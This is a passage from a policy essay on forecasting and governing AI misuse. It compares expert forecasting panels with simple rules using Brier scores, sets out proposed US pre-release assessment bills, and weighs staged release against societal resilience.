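Domain experts should do this alongside generalists with a good forecasting record. The direct evidence for including generalists is weak. Superforecasters came closer than virologists to the result of the laboratory trial, but the difference could have been due to chance. A better reason is that specialists in viruses or software have no special knowledge of how many people will attempt an attack. Biologists also badly underestimated how quickly AI would match virologists on a written test. Each person should answer alone before the group talks.

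The developer then needs something simple to compare the panel with. One common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the misuse occurred and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. Suppose that seven of the 20 misuses occur, and that eight of the 20 had an earlier record with a similar model. A simple rule might give those eight a 50% chance each and the rest 25%, roughly the arrival rates for British species with and without an earlier record. These results are invented:

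| Forecaster | Higher forecasts | Lower forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for everything | 35% for all 20; 7 occurred | None | 0.23 |
| Earlier-record rule | 50% for 8; 4 occurred | 25% for 12; 3 occurred | 0.21 |
| Expert panel | 70% for 8; 5 occurred | 15% for 12; 2 occurred | 0.18 |

The panel does best here, but with only 20 forecasts its lead could easily be luck. The developer would have to pool the results of several releases to find out. Such comparisons are worth making because experts and elaborate methods don't always outperform simple rules. A rule based on earlier British records would have been competitive with the species panel, and OpenAI's replay of past conversations did no better than assuming that nothing would change.

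The developer should publish the hits, false alarms and misses on a date fixed in advance. People who did not make the forecasts should score them, which neither the British species scan nor Sutherland's scan of conservation issues fully managed. The researchers who checked the species scan suggest studying what the missed species had in common and using other measures of success, such as better surveillance or the cost of damage avoided. An AI developer could similarly record which safeguards it added because of a forecast and how many attempts they blocked, since without that record nobody can tell an averted misuse from a false alarm.

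Some forecasts would give attackers ideas. A developer could deposit these with an outside body before release and publish them once a fix is in place, as the DNA-screening researchers did with their findings. Outsiders could still check that nobody had changed the forecasts after they were deposited.

Coverage is harder for one company to measure alone, because each company sees only part of the misuse. Public databases of AI incidents miss a lot, so a shared register that companies had to report to, like Britain's register of species arrivals, would be a better test.

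The developer should also keep some money and staff for misuses that nobody listed. In the scaled-down example, these make up 44% to 60% of the harmful misuses that occur. The right share of the budget may differ, because nobody knows whether unlisted misuses do as much damage as listed ones.

The reserve could pay for staff to look for unusual patterns of use, a way for victims to report harm, and a way to switch off a feature quickly. These measures help against many kinds of misuse.

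### Should release depend on an assessment?

Even with better forecasts, developers and governments would still have to decide how to act on them. One view is that nobody should release a powerful model until someone has assessed it and found the risk acceptable. Under their safety frameworks, several AI companies test for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to assess severe risks before they put their most capable models on the market.

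The United States has so far relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review (described by two members of Congress in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). Three months later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations asked the Senate to make independent evaluation mandatory, arguing that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow.

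*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval first |
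| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would also require companies to report incidents, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The original FRONTIER Act included incident reporting and ongoing assessments, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). If these reports covered misuse as well as accidents, they could become the register that AI forecasters lack.

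This position assumes that assessors can tell beforehand which models will lead to serious harm, which critics doubt. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a blueprint for federal rules, objected that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, agrees that the tests are missing but argues that the government should license private verifiers because this would draw money and talent into building them.

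Both arguments have some merit, but the methods are better developed for some questions than for others. Testers can already measure whether a model finds software flaws, but not how many people will use it to attack hospitals. A rule based on what a model can do is therefore better supported than one that requires an estimate of total harm.

False alarms are also a bigger problem for AI than for imported plants. Australia can turn away many harmless plants for each weed because most of those plants are worth little. A capable model may be worth a great deal, including to people defending against attacks, so few people would support a regulator who blocked 16 harmless models for each dangerous one.

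Mandatory assessment could also help when developers have already foreseen a misuse. The developers of Stable Diffusion and Grok had named the misuses that followed but did little to prevent them. A regulator with the power to block those releases could have insisted on better safeguards without predicting any new misuse.

Timing is a more practical weakness. Hashim and colleagues warn that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Eighteen months ago, Anthropic's newest models were Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, so rules that name particular tests could be out of date before they apply. Regulators would need the power to change the tests.

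### Should developers release in stages and respond quickly?

Another approach is to give a model to a small group, watch what happens, fix problems and then widen access. Developers then don't need to predict every misuse, but the approach depends on misuse appearing while it is still small, someone noticing it, and the developer being able to stop it.

Those assumptions have sometimes held. ElevenLabs announced new restrictions about nine days after launch, and for years British inspectors kept the hornet from establishing itself by destroying nests as they found them. The gradual release of Mythos Preview also showed how slowly people repair software.

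The first users, such as Anthropic's trusted partners, are often unlike the people who would misuse a new capability. Small trials also tend to miss rare misuse. If one user in a million tries a certain attack each month, a month-long trial with 10,000 users has about a 1% chance of including an attempt. After a release to 100 million users, the developer should expect about 100 attempts a month.

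A trial period can also end too soon. OpenAI watched for misuse of GPT-2 for nine months and found almost none, but the misuses it had feared appeared years later with stronger models. Staged release therefore works best for common misuses that do limited damage at first. It is much less suitable for a misuse that could kill thousands of people the first time it succeeds, and it can't work once anyone can download the model's weights.

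### Should society prepare for misuse it cannot prevent?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks, and they want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think keeping them from people who would misuse them will not be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the background to this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

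Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. They criticise many AI executives for ignoring these human and organisational limits, and some of the industry's strongest critics for concentrating on slowing the technology down.

Resilience demands less foresight than the other two approaches. A hospital with good backups can recover from an extortion attack whether or not anyone predicted the attacker or the model. But someone still has to decide what to protect, and preparations for one threat may be useless against another. The US laboratory network and antibiotic stockpile proved essential after the anthrax letters partly because officials had planned for an anthrax attack.

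The record also gives reasons to doubt that governments will prepare in time. In 2001, Dark Winter's organisers warned that vaccine makers could not handle a surge in demand. In the Crimson Contagion exercise 18 years later, American officials found that the country could not make or import enough medical supplies. Software maintainers also fell far behind in fixing the flaws that Mythos Preview found. If human organisations set the pace of change, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, they will also limit how fast society can build defences.

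Attackers face some of the same delays. Criminals took more than five years to routinely use the tailored phishing that researchers had demonstrated before 2018. But a small gang has fewer people to persuade than a health service, and it can use a new model on the day of release.

Money may help defenders catch up. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for work on resilience. How much that helps will depend on whether it funds measures that are useful against many attacks, such as faster software repairs and spare hospital capacity, or defences against a few predicted ones.

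Developers and governments can combine all three approaches, and Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad mix of defences. The right mix depends partly on how a developer releases its model. A company that hosts its model can correct some mistakes after release, but one that publishes the weights has to do its assessment beforehand, and everyone else has to rely on resilience if that assessment is wrong.
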